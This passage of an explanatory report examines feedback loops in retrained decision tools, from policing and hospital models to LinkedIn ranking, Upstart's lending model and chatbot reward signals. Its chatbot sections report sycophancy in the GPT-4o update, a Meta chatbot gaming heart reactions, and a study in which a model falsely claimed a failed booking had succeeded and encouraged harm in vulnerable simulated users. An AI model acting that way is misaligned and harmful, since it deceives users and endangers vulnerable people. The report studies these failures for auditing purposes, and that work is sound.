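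Hardt proves that regularization, a penalty that pulls predictions towards zero, can make retraining converge for any positive *b*. A penalty of size *p* divides the whole right-hand side by 1 + *p*. He concludes that even if a click depends 90% on where a website displays an item and 10% on its quality, repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality.

This is good news for a website that wants to find good videos, but less reassuring for a court, because the stable signal includes any prejudice that users would have without the tool. Suppose users always add 0.04 for group B and nothing for group A, and the agency applies a penalty of 0.1. Group B's score then settles at 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.20, and group A's falls towards zero. The penalty has stopped the runaway, but both scores are now wrong, and their order reflects only the users' markup. Hardt stresses that retraining preserves the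 stable signal's ranking, not the absolute numbers. Scoring tools with fixed cut-offs need the numbers as well.

His formula also lets an agency calculate where the score will settle from three successive versions. With users who hold a fixed view, the score starts at 0.30 and rises by 0.06, then by 0.03. Dividing the second change by the first gives *b* = 0.5, so the score will settle at 0.30 + 0.06 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.42. With a constant markup, both changes are 0.02, so *b* is 1 and the score never settles. Hardt notes that the calculation fails if the users' behaviour or the surrounding conditions change between versions.

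### Patrols that find crime where they look

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows that a feedback loop can run away even when every record is true. The paper studies software that decides where to send police. In its simplest model, one officer covers two areas, and an urn of balls, coloured by area, represents the crime records. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn.

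If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the software eventually sends the officer to the second area every day. The slightly higher rate there produces a few more records, which lead to more visits and then more records. If the two areas have identical crime rates, the split of visits settles at a random value that depends on the records the software started with, so the split never reliably shows that the rates are equal.

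Ensign and colleagues repeated the exercise with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. They estimated true rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day in the two areas with the most recorded incidents. If police were assigned in proportion to those rates, 56.7% of them would go to the first area, but in the urn simulation all of them ended up there.

Reports from residents help because they arrive whether or not police are present. If reports and police discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives the first area about 60% of the police, which is much closer to the right answer but still too high. A simulation of PredPol, a commercial product, was less predictable than the urn, with allocations that varied widely from run to run and did not settle on the correct split.

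The fix is to discard records from an area in proportion to how often the software sends police there. If it sends them to one of two areas 90% of the time, it should ignore 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. This leaves the two areas equally represented. In the simulations, the urn then learned the correct split, and PredPol fluctuated around it.

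The repair assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people more aggressively in one area, discarding records in proportion to visits does not remove the resulting bias. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions might fail if this assumption is wrong. They also point out that hiring tools have a similar feedback loop, because employers learn how well applicants perform only if they hire them.

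### Errors that become part of the record

In a hospital, a wrong prediction can cause the outcome it predicts. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that wrongly predicts a patient's death. Doctors then move the patient from intensive care to palliative care, and the patient dies. The patient's record now matches the prediction, and the next model is trained on that record.

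A simulation of this retraining used about 31,000 records from a Boston intensive care unit. The first models learned to predict death within 48 hours from 1996–1998 data, and the simulation then updated them every year until 2019. Whenever a model wrongly predicted death, the simulation changed the patient's record from survival to death.

Ordinary design choices affected how fast the models deteriorated. The cut-off that looked best at launch wrongly flagged 19% of the survivors. A stricter cut-off that flagged 9% performed slightly worse at first, but after 2002 its models ranked patients by risk better on average. When the false positive rate started at 20%, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than a simple logistic regression, because it was flexible enough to learn the false deaths in detail. Frequent updates did extra harm only if the hospital trained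 on a recent window of data instead of keeping all its old data.

A model retrained on its users' decisions deteriorates more slowly when users catch some of its mistakes. A model that wrongly flagged 20% of survivors, but whose users caught half of those errors at random, deteriorated less than a model that wrongly flagged 10% and whose users caught none. The stricter threshold of the second model removed only borderline errors, whereas the first model's users also caught some errors made with high confidence.

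To clean the data afterwards, Adam and colleagues tried several methods of finding the false records. On a separate set of credit data, none did better than chance. For the hospital data, the most effective remedy was to retrain the model without any patient whose death it had predicted. This removes all the false deaths, but it also removes the deaths the model predicted correctly.

The main simulation is a deliberate worst case, in which every false alarm comes true because nobody questions the model. It also leaves out correct predictions that lead doctors to save a patient. There is less evidence from real systems. Adam and colleagues cite one analysis, which found that price estimates from the property website Zillow amplified errors in the housing market, especially after Zillow had overestimated a price.

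### Users who improve on the model

In most of these simulations, users can do little except follow the model's recommendations. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) considers users who sometimes improve on them. It describes a hypothetical company that trains each new model on decisions people made with the previous model's help, and that cannot check whether those decisions were correct.

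Quality rises with each retraining if people using the model make better decisions than the model alone, and falls if they make worse ones. The rise or fall stops when people's changes to the model's output no longer make any difference on average. The company cannot tell whether quality is rising or falling, because it measures only how well the model matches its users' decisions.

To estimate what people would do, Sühr and colleagues gave 1,408 participants ten puzzles each. Participants had to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, with suggestions from models of varying quality. They improved on the suggestions at many levels of quality, but sometimes submitted worse answers than the model suggested, even though the two were easy to compare. Financial rewards for good answers did not help. These results suggest that the retraining loop would settle at about 92% of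 the best possible value.

That figure is a projection that assumes each new model copies people's answers perfectly, which is a strong assumption for tasks other than puzzles. A model retrained on the decisions of child protection workers, for example, could not make the phone calls that informed those decisions.

### Asking lay people what is unfair

In these loops, the model picks up users' views as a by-product of their work. Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, instead asked people which decisions were unfair and retrained a credit model on their answers. Some of the same researchers had found in an earlier experiment that such feedback improved one measure of fairness for one factor. The 2023 studies used a more complex model and more measures of fairness.

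The model learned from 70,000 past loans to predict which clients would have difficulty repaying. It used 49 factors, including gender, marital status and age. In the first study, 58 people without a background in AI spent 20 minutes looking through 1,000 applications. They marked decisions as fair or unfair, and 49 of them also changed how much weight the model should give to particular factors. They did not see what effect their feedback had.

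Taka and colleagues added this feedback to the training data in three ways. The first used every marked application and reversed the outcome if the participant had called the decision unfair. The second used only the applications marked unfair, also with the outcome reversed. The third used both fair and unfair marks, along with the participants' suggested weights. For each method, they built a pooled model from everyone's feedback and a personal model for each participant.

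The table gives the results for the pooled models. Consistency measures whether similar applicants get the same decision, and the Theil index measures inequality between individuals. The acceptance ratio is the lowest group acceptance rate divided by the highest. The equal opportunity gap is the difference between groups in true positive rates, and the average odds gap also includes false positive rates. The ideal value is 1 for the acceptance ratio and zero for the Theil index and both gaps. Cells with three numbers give gender, marital status and age, in that order.

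| | Original model | All marks | "Unfair" marks only | Marks and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.59% | 66.11% | 64.95% | 65.53% |
| Consistency | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Theil index | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Acceptance ratio | 0.76 / 0.65 / 0.46 | 0.77 / 0.66 / 0.47 | 0.77 / 0.68 / 0.47 | 0.77 / 0.67 / 0.47 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.14 / 0.23 / 0.39 | 0.13 / 0.21 / 0.38 | 0.14 / 0.19 / 0.38 | 0.13 / 0.19 / 0.38 |
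| Average odds gap | 0.15 / 0.27 / 0.43 | 0.14 / 0.28 / 0.43 | 0.14 / 0.24 / 0.43 | 0.14 / 0.26 / 0.44 |

Before rounding, the acceptance ratio and the equal opportunity gap improved for all three factors under every method, though mostly by very little. The clearest gain was for marital status. Accuracy fell slightly each time. Fairness between individuals mostly got worse, though consistency improved slightly under two of the methods. The gap between genders in how reliable the model's positive predictions were also widened under all three methods, although it started at only about 0.02.

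Participants' feedback varied widely around the average. About a quarter of them gave feedback that lowered the acceptance ratio for gender in their personal models. Participants' age, gender and ethnicity did not explain the differences. Many also considered factors other than legally protected groups. More participants changed the weight on car ownership (39) than on gender (28), and Taka and colleagues suggest that some may have judged fairness by whether an applicant could afford the loan.

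In the second study, 66 people gave feedback on a new model trained on 10,000 loans. The model retrained after each piece of feedback, and the screen showed how acceptance ratios and average odds gaps had changed. Participants could undo their last change. Taka and colleagues later pooled this feedback too, and added a counterfactual score, which measures how often a decision stays the same when only the applicant's gender, marital status or age changes.

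| | Original model | "Unfair" marks only | Marks and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
| Consistency | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Acceptance ratio | 0.85 / 0.71 / 0.68 | 0.83 / 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.78 / 0.69 / 0.53 |
| Average odds gap | 0.14 / 0.24 / 0.34 | 0.16 / 0.23 / 0.39 | 0.20 / 0.24 / 0.42 |
| Counterfactual score | 0.88 / 0.92 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.93 / 0.84 | 0.88 / 0.94 / 0.85 |

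These participants had more information than the first group, yet their pooled feedback made the model less fair by gender and age on both group measures. With weights included, the acceptance ratio for gender fell below 0.8, the lowest ratio Taka and colleagues treat as fair.

One explanation is that each participant saw only how their corrections affected a personal model. In those models, the average odds gap for age shrank by 5–7% on average, although the acceptance ratio for age got worse. Combining everyone's corrections produced a model that nobody had seen or approved. Participants also saw the applications in the same order, so many rated the same ones, and the pooled data could contain one application several times with conflicting answers.

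Participants may also have wanted something the screen did not show. When Taka and colleagues asked what fairness meant in lending, the most common answer, chosen by 31 of the 66, was to treat people the same whether or not the law protects them. The counterfactual score, which is the closest match to that idea, barely changed.

The small changes deserve little weight because the second study tested its models on only 1,000 loans. The fall in accuracy from 69.9% to 69.2%, for example, amounts to seven decisions. The fall in the acceptance ratio for age from 0.68 to 0.53 is harder to dismiss. Participants were paid volunteers under time pressure, not loan officers or rejected applicants. They never gave feedback on a pooled model, so the experiment shows only the effect of one round of pooled feedback. Taka and colleagues conclude that lay feedback can improve fairness, but warn that a malicious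 participant could use the same process to make a model less fair.

### Choosing what the model learns from

The most obvious remedy is to train the model on outcomes instead of users' decisions. The model then no longer copies users directly, but some outcomes are still missing, and the recorded outcome may be a poor measure of what the agency cares about. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) cites health care research in which predicting a poorly chosen outcome introduced racial disparities in access to care. Arrests can be a similarly poor measure of crime.

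Another option is to train the model on users' decisions only where users agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tests a method that combines observed outcomes with decisions on which experts are consistent. This is useful where outcomes are missing. For example, if every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, there is no data on whether those defendants would appear in court, but the model can still learn from the judges' agreement. In simulations with selective labels, the combined method did best in every case except one type, which the paper identifies as the method's failure mode.

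However, experts can agree because they share a prejudice or are following the same order, so agreement does not prove expertise. By 2018, ICE's New York office was detaining nearly everyone, regardless of risk. A model retrained on those decisions as if they reflected expert knowledge would learn to rate nearly everyone as dangerous.

Agencies can also find out what users think before the score influences them. Adam and colleagues suggest recording doctors' opinions just before and just after they see a prediction, for a random sample of patients. In a court, doing the same with judges would help distinguish those who hold a fixed view from those who add a little to the tool's score, whatever it is. Retraining has very different effects in the two cases.

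Including some of these independent opinions in the training data would stop a runaway, but a small share may stop it too late. Suppose users who see the score always add 0.04, while users who do not see it would give the same person 0.35. If a fraction *f* of the opinions used for retraining is independent, the score settles at:

0.35 + 0.04 × (1 − *f*) / *f*

The score settles at 0.39 when half of the opinions are independent, but at 0.71 when only a tenth are. The second score is twice what users would have given on their own.

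## Products that learn from ratings and clicks

Companies can retrain commercial products much faster than courts can retrain their scoring tools, because every click, message or rating can become training data. Developers also have aims that users' reactions don't measure, such as fairness or honesty. Giving users' reactions more weight can make a product worse at meeting those aims.

### What a hiring search learns from recruiters

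LinkedIn's Recruiter product lets employers search the site's members for people to hire. A search engine retrieves the members who match the recruiter's criteria, then machine-learned models score and rank them. Ideally the models would predict who gets and accepts a job offer, but *Talent Search and Recommendation Systems at LinkedIn* (Geyik, Guo and colleagues, 2018) explains that data on offers and acceptances may arrive late or not at all. LinkedIn instead retrained its models periodically on logs of what recruiters did with the search results and how candidates replied. According to *Towards Deep and Representation Learning for Talent Search at LinkedIn* (2018), the key business metric was recruiters' messages that candidates answered positively.

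When a search tool learns from accepted messages, a recruiter's decision to message someone affects who ranks highly in later searches. Suppose the men and women in a search are equally qualified and equally interested, but recruiters message 10% of the men they see and 8% of the women. A model that correctly predicts accepted messages will score the women lower, so they will appear further down the page, where fewer recruiters see them. The scores are still calibrated, because women do receive fewer messages, so checking the model against recruiters' behaviour can't reveal a bias in that behaviour.

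### A fairness step after the ranking

LinkedIn's best-known correction reorders search results without changing candidates' scores. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, set the target shares of men and women for each search to match their shares among all candidates who meet the recruiter's criteria. The software fills the list from the top. If a gender is about to fall below its target share of the list so far, rounded down to a whole person, the next place goes to that gender's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise, the place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any gender that hasn't yet reached its target share, rounded up.

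In this invented search, 60% of the matching candidates are men and 40% are women:

| Place | Order by score alone | Order after the fairness step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, 0.95 | Man, 0.95 |
| 2 | Man, 0.93 | Man, 0.93 |
| 3 | Man, 0.92 | Woman, 0.90 |
| 4 | Man, 0.91 | Man, 0.92 |
| 5 | Woman, 0.90 | Woman, 0.84 |

In 2018, LinkedIn ran a three-week trial with hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users and gave a random half the reordered results. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. In the top 100 results, the worse-represented gender's average shortfall from its target fell from about 23% to about 1%. Recruiters sent about as many messages as before, and candidates accepted about as many. LinkedIn then extended the reordering to all Recruiter users.

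The 33% figure exaggerates the original problem, because a search counted as representative only if every gender met its minimum at every place in the list. A ranking that ignored gender would often fail that test by chance. The trial also can't show how much of the gap came from recruiters' preferences, and it was probably too short to show how models retrained on the reordered results would behave.

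Geyik and colleagues put the correction after the ranking partly because the models and their factors keep changing and because other factors can stand in for gender. Since the correction works with whatever scores the latest model produces, retraining the model can't easily undo it. But the target depends on the recruiter's criteria, so a search that excludes qualified women also lowers the target for women. The correction also keeps candidates of the same gender in order of score, which preserves any preference recruiters have for, say, particular universities.

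LinkedIn later reclassified representative ranking as a matter of "product equity", which covers decisions about what a product should achieve. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) separate these decisions from "equal AI treatment", which they require the company's models to provide. For rankings of people, equal treatment means calibrated scores. In a feature that recommends profiles, they found that women formed more connections than men with the same score, so the model was underrating women. They tried to correct this without using gender, but eventually decided to use it.

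They also concede that calibrated scores can preserve existing inequality. If members of a group have rarely used the site, the model may score them near zero and never show them, so it gets no evidence that any of them are qualified. They propose exploration, in which the product would use perhaps 5% of sessions to show people who might be qualified but about whom it has little data, and the results would feed into retraining. They illustrate the benefits with hypothetical figures.

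Evidence from outside LinkedIn is less favourable. For *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches between December 2024 and May 2025. Minority groups were under-represented near the top of many searches, and some groups' positions changed more from day to day than others'. LinkedIn's 2019 rule allows some under-representation, because a gender that makes up 10% of the matching candidates is not guaranteed a place until position ten.

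Behzad and colleagues worked without LinkedIn's cooperation. They used a cheaper version of Recruiter that hides people outside the account holder's extended network, so they chose some searches with almost no hidden candidates to limit the effect. They inferred gender mainly from first names. Outsiders can't tell whether LinkedIn has changed its fairness step since 2019, or how much recruiters' feedback contributed to the gaps.

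Recruiters' preferences may now affect the results they see more directly. ERE Weekly reports that LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, which became available to all Recruiter customers in September 2025, adapts over time to each recruiter and organization. A biased recruiter's choices could then influence their own results without other people's choices diluting the effect.

### Testing a lender's model

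Lending models predict repayment, so they don't depend on users' ratings in the same way. The pressure on them comes partly from the people who supply the money. The US company Upstart has a model that helps lenders decide whom to approve and what to charge. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that Upstart's use of education data penalized people who had attended colleges that mainly serve minorities. Upstart disputed this, but that December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model independently.

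Before testing began, Upstart changed the model to use graduates' average income instead of grouping colleges by their students' entrance test scores. It also adjusted the incomes so that minority-serving colleges and other colleges had the same average. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn 10% more than the average for such colleges now counts as 10% above average overall.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of four public reports, summarizes the tests. The monitor first looked for proxies, meaning factors that help the model solely or largely because they correlate with race, sex or another protected characteristic. It found no strong evidence of any. But it examined factors one at a time, so it could have missed a proxy that the model creates by combining several.

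The monitor then compared approval rates by dividing each group's rate by that of a comparison group. If a lender approves 34% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.85. The monitor considered a gap large enough to matter if the ratio was below 0.90 and the difference was statistically significant. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. Differences in the interest rates that Black, Hispanic and female borrowers paid were too small to count.

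The approval gap did not by itself show illegal discrimination. Relman Colfax had explained in 2021 that it measured the gap without adjusting for creditworthiness. Upstart told National Mortgage News that such gaps were an industry-wide problem caused by decades of racial inequity, including in credit scores. Under the legal test the monitor applied, the gap required Upstart to look for a less discriminatory model that would serve its legitimate business needs.

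### How much accuracy to give up

The monitor found an alternative model with a smaller disparity for Black applicants and believed it was probably viable. But Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished the analysis. The monitor could no longer recommend a replacement for the version in use, so it recommended a procedure for future updates.

Upstart accepted most of that procedure, including disparity tests before every update and the 0.90 threshold, but rejected the monitor's way of deciding whether an alternative was accurate enough. The original agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), required only that alternatives "maintain the Model's predictiveness", which could be read in two ways.

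Suppose the current model scores 0.800 on a measure of accuracy, but its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.790 to 0.810. A less discriminatory model scores 0.796. The monitor would accept it because 0.796 is within that range. Upstart would compare the two models directly. If both are tested on the same applicants, much of the random variation affects them equally and cancels out, so the difference might be 0.004, give or take 0.001. Upstart would conclude that the alternative is reliably less accurate.

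Upstart's comparison is the better way to find out whether one model is more accurate. The monitor was asking whether the difference would matter in practice, because a company can be certain that a loss of accuracy is real even when the loss is trivial.

Upstart argued that it depends on money from lenders and investors who are very sensitive to accuracy. Its model predicts both default and early repayment to forecast the cash flow from each loan. The monitor found that a potential alternative model was almost indistinguishable from the existing one at predicting default alone, but its analysis of the wider business effects gave mixed results. The monitor acknowledged that a court might adopt Upstart's stricter standard.

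Relman Colfax, the monitor, warned that under a strict standard, companies would rarely or never adopt less discriminatory models, and testing could become "window-dressing". A company trains its existing model to do as well as possible on its chosen measure, so an alternative that also reduces disparities will often score slightly lower. Relman Colfax suggested comparing this loss with losses the company already tolerates. For example, a lender that keeps using a model until its performance has fallen by 5% would struggle to justify rejecting a fairer one over a smaller drop.

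Upstart and the monitor never resolved the dispute. Upstart said its own approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. The final report shows how a company's accuracy standard can determine which fairness improvements reach its customers. It does not track approval ratios from version to version, so it is not evidence that updates made the model less fair.

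### The GPT-4o update

Chatbots learn from ratings more directly. After a language model has learned to imitate good answers, developers often train it further with reward signals, which are scores for how good its answers are. The model writes several answers to a question, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually combine several signals, such as scores for accuracy, safety and how much users like the answer.

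The weights on these signals are a kind of scoring rule. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. The developer's main signal favours an answer that points out the flaws, while a signal based on user ratings favours praise. If *w* is the weight on user ratings, then:

Total reward = (1 − *w*) × main signal + *w* × user-rating signal

| Answer | Main signal | User-rating signal | Total if *w* = 0.1 | Total if *w* = 0.4 |
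|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaws | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

With these invented numbers, praise wins once *w* exceeds about 0.29, although neither signal has changed its rating of either answer.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Friday, April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, which researchers call sycophancy. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it gave the model new instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

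OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". A fuller account published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Neither account gives the weights of the reward signals or an experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so OpenAI's explanation of the ratings' role is an early judgment.

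OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, had mostly good results, but none of the offline tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small trial with real users also went well, but it was weak evidence because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how much they used the product. A model trained to earn approval would probably do well on those measures whether or not its answers were honest.

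Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the model anyway because users in the trial liked it, and later called that decision a mistake. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good.

The update undermined OpenAI's aim of honesty. OpenAI did not report that the update also affected fairness between groups, such as by treating men and women or people of different races differently. The case is therefore evidence only that an added user signal can outweigh a developer's own aim.

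### What ratings reward

A live experiment at Meta isolates the effect of user reactions better than OpenAI's accounts do. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which chatbot replies would receive a heart emoji and used its predictions as a reward signal. They randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight this signal had received in training.

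| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score in offline tests | Baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a chatbot's reply a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version trained with the most weight on hearts learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't ending the conversation. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Only about one reply in a thousand received a heart, so a small number of reactions changed the chatbot's behaviour for all users.

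Meta had a commercial reason to choose hearts, because users who gave more of them early on were more likely to be active a week later. But the heart signal sometimes penalized the chatbot for correctly refusing a harmful request. Filtering the training data barely reduced this problem, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety signal to counteract it. They considered the middle version a reasonable compromise.

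Ratings can also reward deception when users don't know what the model has done. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one task, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. The model learned to claim falsely that the booking had succeeded, because the users couldn't see the failure and rated that answer higher.

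In another task, the model acted as a therapist. Only 2% of the simulated users would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour, but it learned to recognize those users and encourage that behaviour, while giving the rest appropriate advice. The trained models often did no worse on standard tests for sycophancy than they had before training. This result is closer to unequal treatment, because a vulnerable minority received worse advice. However, the simulation described those users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which probably made them easier to identify than real people would be.

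Flattery in language models also has sources other than user ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented language models after each stage of training. On three measures of sycophancy, the models already had at least 92% of their later score before developers trained them on preferences between answers. The preference stage increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These results make it doubtful that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy in general. They are weaker evidence about GPT-4o, where OpenAI added live user ratings to a model already in use.

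The preferences a product learns also depend on who gives the ratings. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared three sets of human preferences. For each set, they measured how often people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less. Only real users voting on an open website favoured agreement more strongly when the user made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim than they did across all claims. Their difference was +23.4 points for those mistaken claims and +8.6 across all claims. The corresponding figures were +3.4 and +10.6 among paid workers playing the role of users, and −2.3 and +1.5 in a project that recruited people from five countries to study diverse values.

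Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that a product can become more sycophantic without retraining. When they placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

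## Detecting a shift from one version to the next

A court's detention rate may rise after an update because the tool's rule changed, because the police started arresting different people, or because the judges became stricter. An auditor has to separate these causes, but the court's monthly figures combine their effects.

Suppose a court's tool recommends detention for 20% of defendants and release for the rest. Judges detain 90% of the people it recommends detaining and 10% of the others, so they detain 26% of defendants overall. The court then edits the rule to recommend detention for one more kind of defendant, who makes up 10% of cases. In the same month, the police change their priorities, and the share of defendants the old rule would have recommended detaining rises from 20% to 25%. The judges dislike the new rule and start following only 70% of its recommendations to detain.

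| Rule | Caseload | Judges' behaviour | Tool recommends detention | Judges detain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 20% | 26% |
| Old | New | Old | 25% | 30% |
| New | New | Old | 35% | 38% |
| New | New | New | 35% | 31% |

The court's records contain only the top and bottom rows, so detention seems to have risen by 5 points. The new caseload raised it by 4 points and the new rule by 8, but the judges' resistance lowered it by 7.

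An auditor can calculate the recommendation rate in the second row exactly by running the new cases through the old rule. The detention rates in the two middle rows are estimates, because calculating them requires assuming that judges would have responded to the tool as they did before.

### Replaying the same cases

Replay measures the effect of the rule by keeping everything else fixed. It has five steps:

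1. Save a working copy of every version, including the cut-offs, the decision table and the code that turns raw records into factors. For a retrained model, save the fitted weights too.
2. Choose one set of cases and freeze the recorded facts about each person. Include race, sex and nationality if possible, even if the tool doesn't use them.
3. Run each case through the version that was in use at the time, and check that the result matches the one on file.
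4. Run every case through every version.
5. Compare each person's score, risk level and recommendation across versions, and count the moves in each direction for each group.

Every run uses the same people and records and involves no user, so any change in the output must come from the rule. An auditor can also apply the edits one at a time and in combination. Testing them this way showed that the man with the drug conviction lost his release recommendation only when ICE's changes to the points and the cut-offs were combined.

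It is best to replay cases from both before and after an update and report the results separately, because either set alone can miss a change. The RCA's 2015 rule gave 14 points to people who had entered the country without authorization after January 1, 2014. A replay of cases from 2013 would miss this factor, because nobody assessed in 2013 could have entered after that date. Cases from after an update may lack information that the old rule used, if the agency has stopped recording it.

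Many rules count only convictions from the past five years, so the auditor has to calculate every factor as of the original assessment date. Otherwise some people's scores will fall simply because time has passed.

The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes how the researchers who review PATTERN, the federal prison tool, compared two versions of it. They scored everyone in federal custody on November 28, 2020, under both version 1.2 and a provisional version 1.3 with corrected weights. Bureau of Prisons staff did the same calculation independently, and the versions were compared only after the two teams' results matched.

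About one prisoner in ten changed risk level, and 4.2% of the men and 4.5% of the women moved between low and medium risk. A chart of risk levels would not have shown most of these changes, because the reviewers had chosen the new cut-offs to keep the share of prisoners at each level about the same, and the people who moved up roughly balanced those who moved down.

The risk levels that Bureau staff worked out by hand differed from the software's for more than 20% of the people in custody, which shows why replayed results are also worth checking against the files. Hand scoring therefore affected about twice as many people as the new weights did. Staff had entered only the final risk level into the computer, so researchers had to collect paper forms to find the mistakes, which were most common in complicated items such as disciplinary incidents and completed programmes. The Bureau automated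 the scoring in August 2021.

### How users respond to the new output

A replay shows only how the tool's recommendations change. If users nearly always follow the tool, that is a good guide to how their decisions change. Hausman found that ICE officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, so a replay of the 2017 revision should estimate its effect on decisions fairly well. But the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, so a replay in their city would probably exaggerate the effect of a harsher rule.

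Users may also respond to the same change differently depending on the group a person belongs to. Suppose an update moves equal numbers of Black and white defendants from low to moderate risk. Replay would show no change in the gap in their risk ratings. But if judges treat "moderate" as a reason to detain Black defendants and not white ones, the gap in detention will grow.

An agency could measure how users respond to the new version by applying it to a random half of cases for a few weeks. Both halves would involve similar people and be decided during the same political events, so any difference in decisions too large to be chance would come from the new version and users' reaction to it. Randomizing whole offices would be easier, but ICE has only 24 field offices, so a few unusual ones could distort the result.

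Replay also can't determine whether a new version predicts better than the old one. That comparison requires outcome data, and the agency can't observe some outcomes for people it detains.

### How many cases a live comparison needs

When an agency compares decisions or outcomes under two versions, it is comparing different people, so chance alone will produce some difference. The usual formula for the number of cases needed under each version is:

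*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the rate, such as the share of people detained, and *d* is the smallest change the agency wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of comparisons in which nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the comparison 80% power, meaning it will detect a real change of size *d* four times out of five.

For a detention rate of 20% and a change of 2 percentage points, the formula gives 7.84 × 2 × 0.16 / 0.0004, or about 6,300 cases per version. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many, about 25,000.

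Fairness comparisons need more data because they usually concern a gap between two groups. A change in a gap involves four rates, one for each group under each version, and each of them adds some random error. The 2 in the formula becomes a 4:

*n* = 7.84 × 4 × 0.16 / 0.0004

If the two groups are equal in size, the agency needs about 12,500 cases per group under each version, or 50,000 in total. If one group makes up only 10% of the caseload, the agency needs about 7,000 people from that group under each version, so it has to wait for about 70,000 cases per version.

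Many groups in the federal prison system are small, even though the system is large. The table takes the size of each group from the Institute's sample of prisoners released in fiscal year 2019. It assumes two years with groups of these sizes, one under each version, and a rate of 20% in every group.

| Groups compared | People per version | Smallest change in the gap detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
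| Black and white men | 14,750 and 10,869 | 2.0 points |
| Black and white women | 1,237 and 2,112 | 5.7 points |
| Native American and white women | 248 and 2,112 | 10.6 points |
| Asian and white women | 96 and 2,112 | 16.5 points |

These figures would be about a quarter larger for an outcome with a rate near 50%. An annual review could therefore miss a serious shift affecting Native American women, and a finding of "no significant change" for them would be weak evidence that no such shift had occurred.

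Replay needs far fewer cases than a live comparison because it scores the same people under both versions. Suppose an update moves 3% of people from release to detention and 1% the other way, a net change of 2 percentage points. Detecting this would take about 780 replayed cases, compared with 6,300 under each version in a live comparison with the same power.

A large sample only rules out chance as the cause of a shift. If the caseload changed between versions along with the rule, an estimate from 50,000 cases will give their combined effect precisely but won't show how much of it came from the rule.

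### Small updates that add up

A tool can get worse even though every update passes testing, if each update is compared only with the previous version. Suppose a lender lets each update widen the gap in approval rates between two groups by up to one percentage point. A 5-point gap could then grow to 15 points after ten updates. If the lender instead measures the one-point limit from the original version, the gap can't exceed 6 points.

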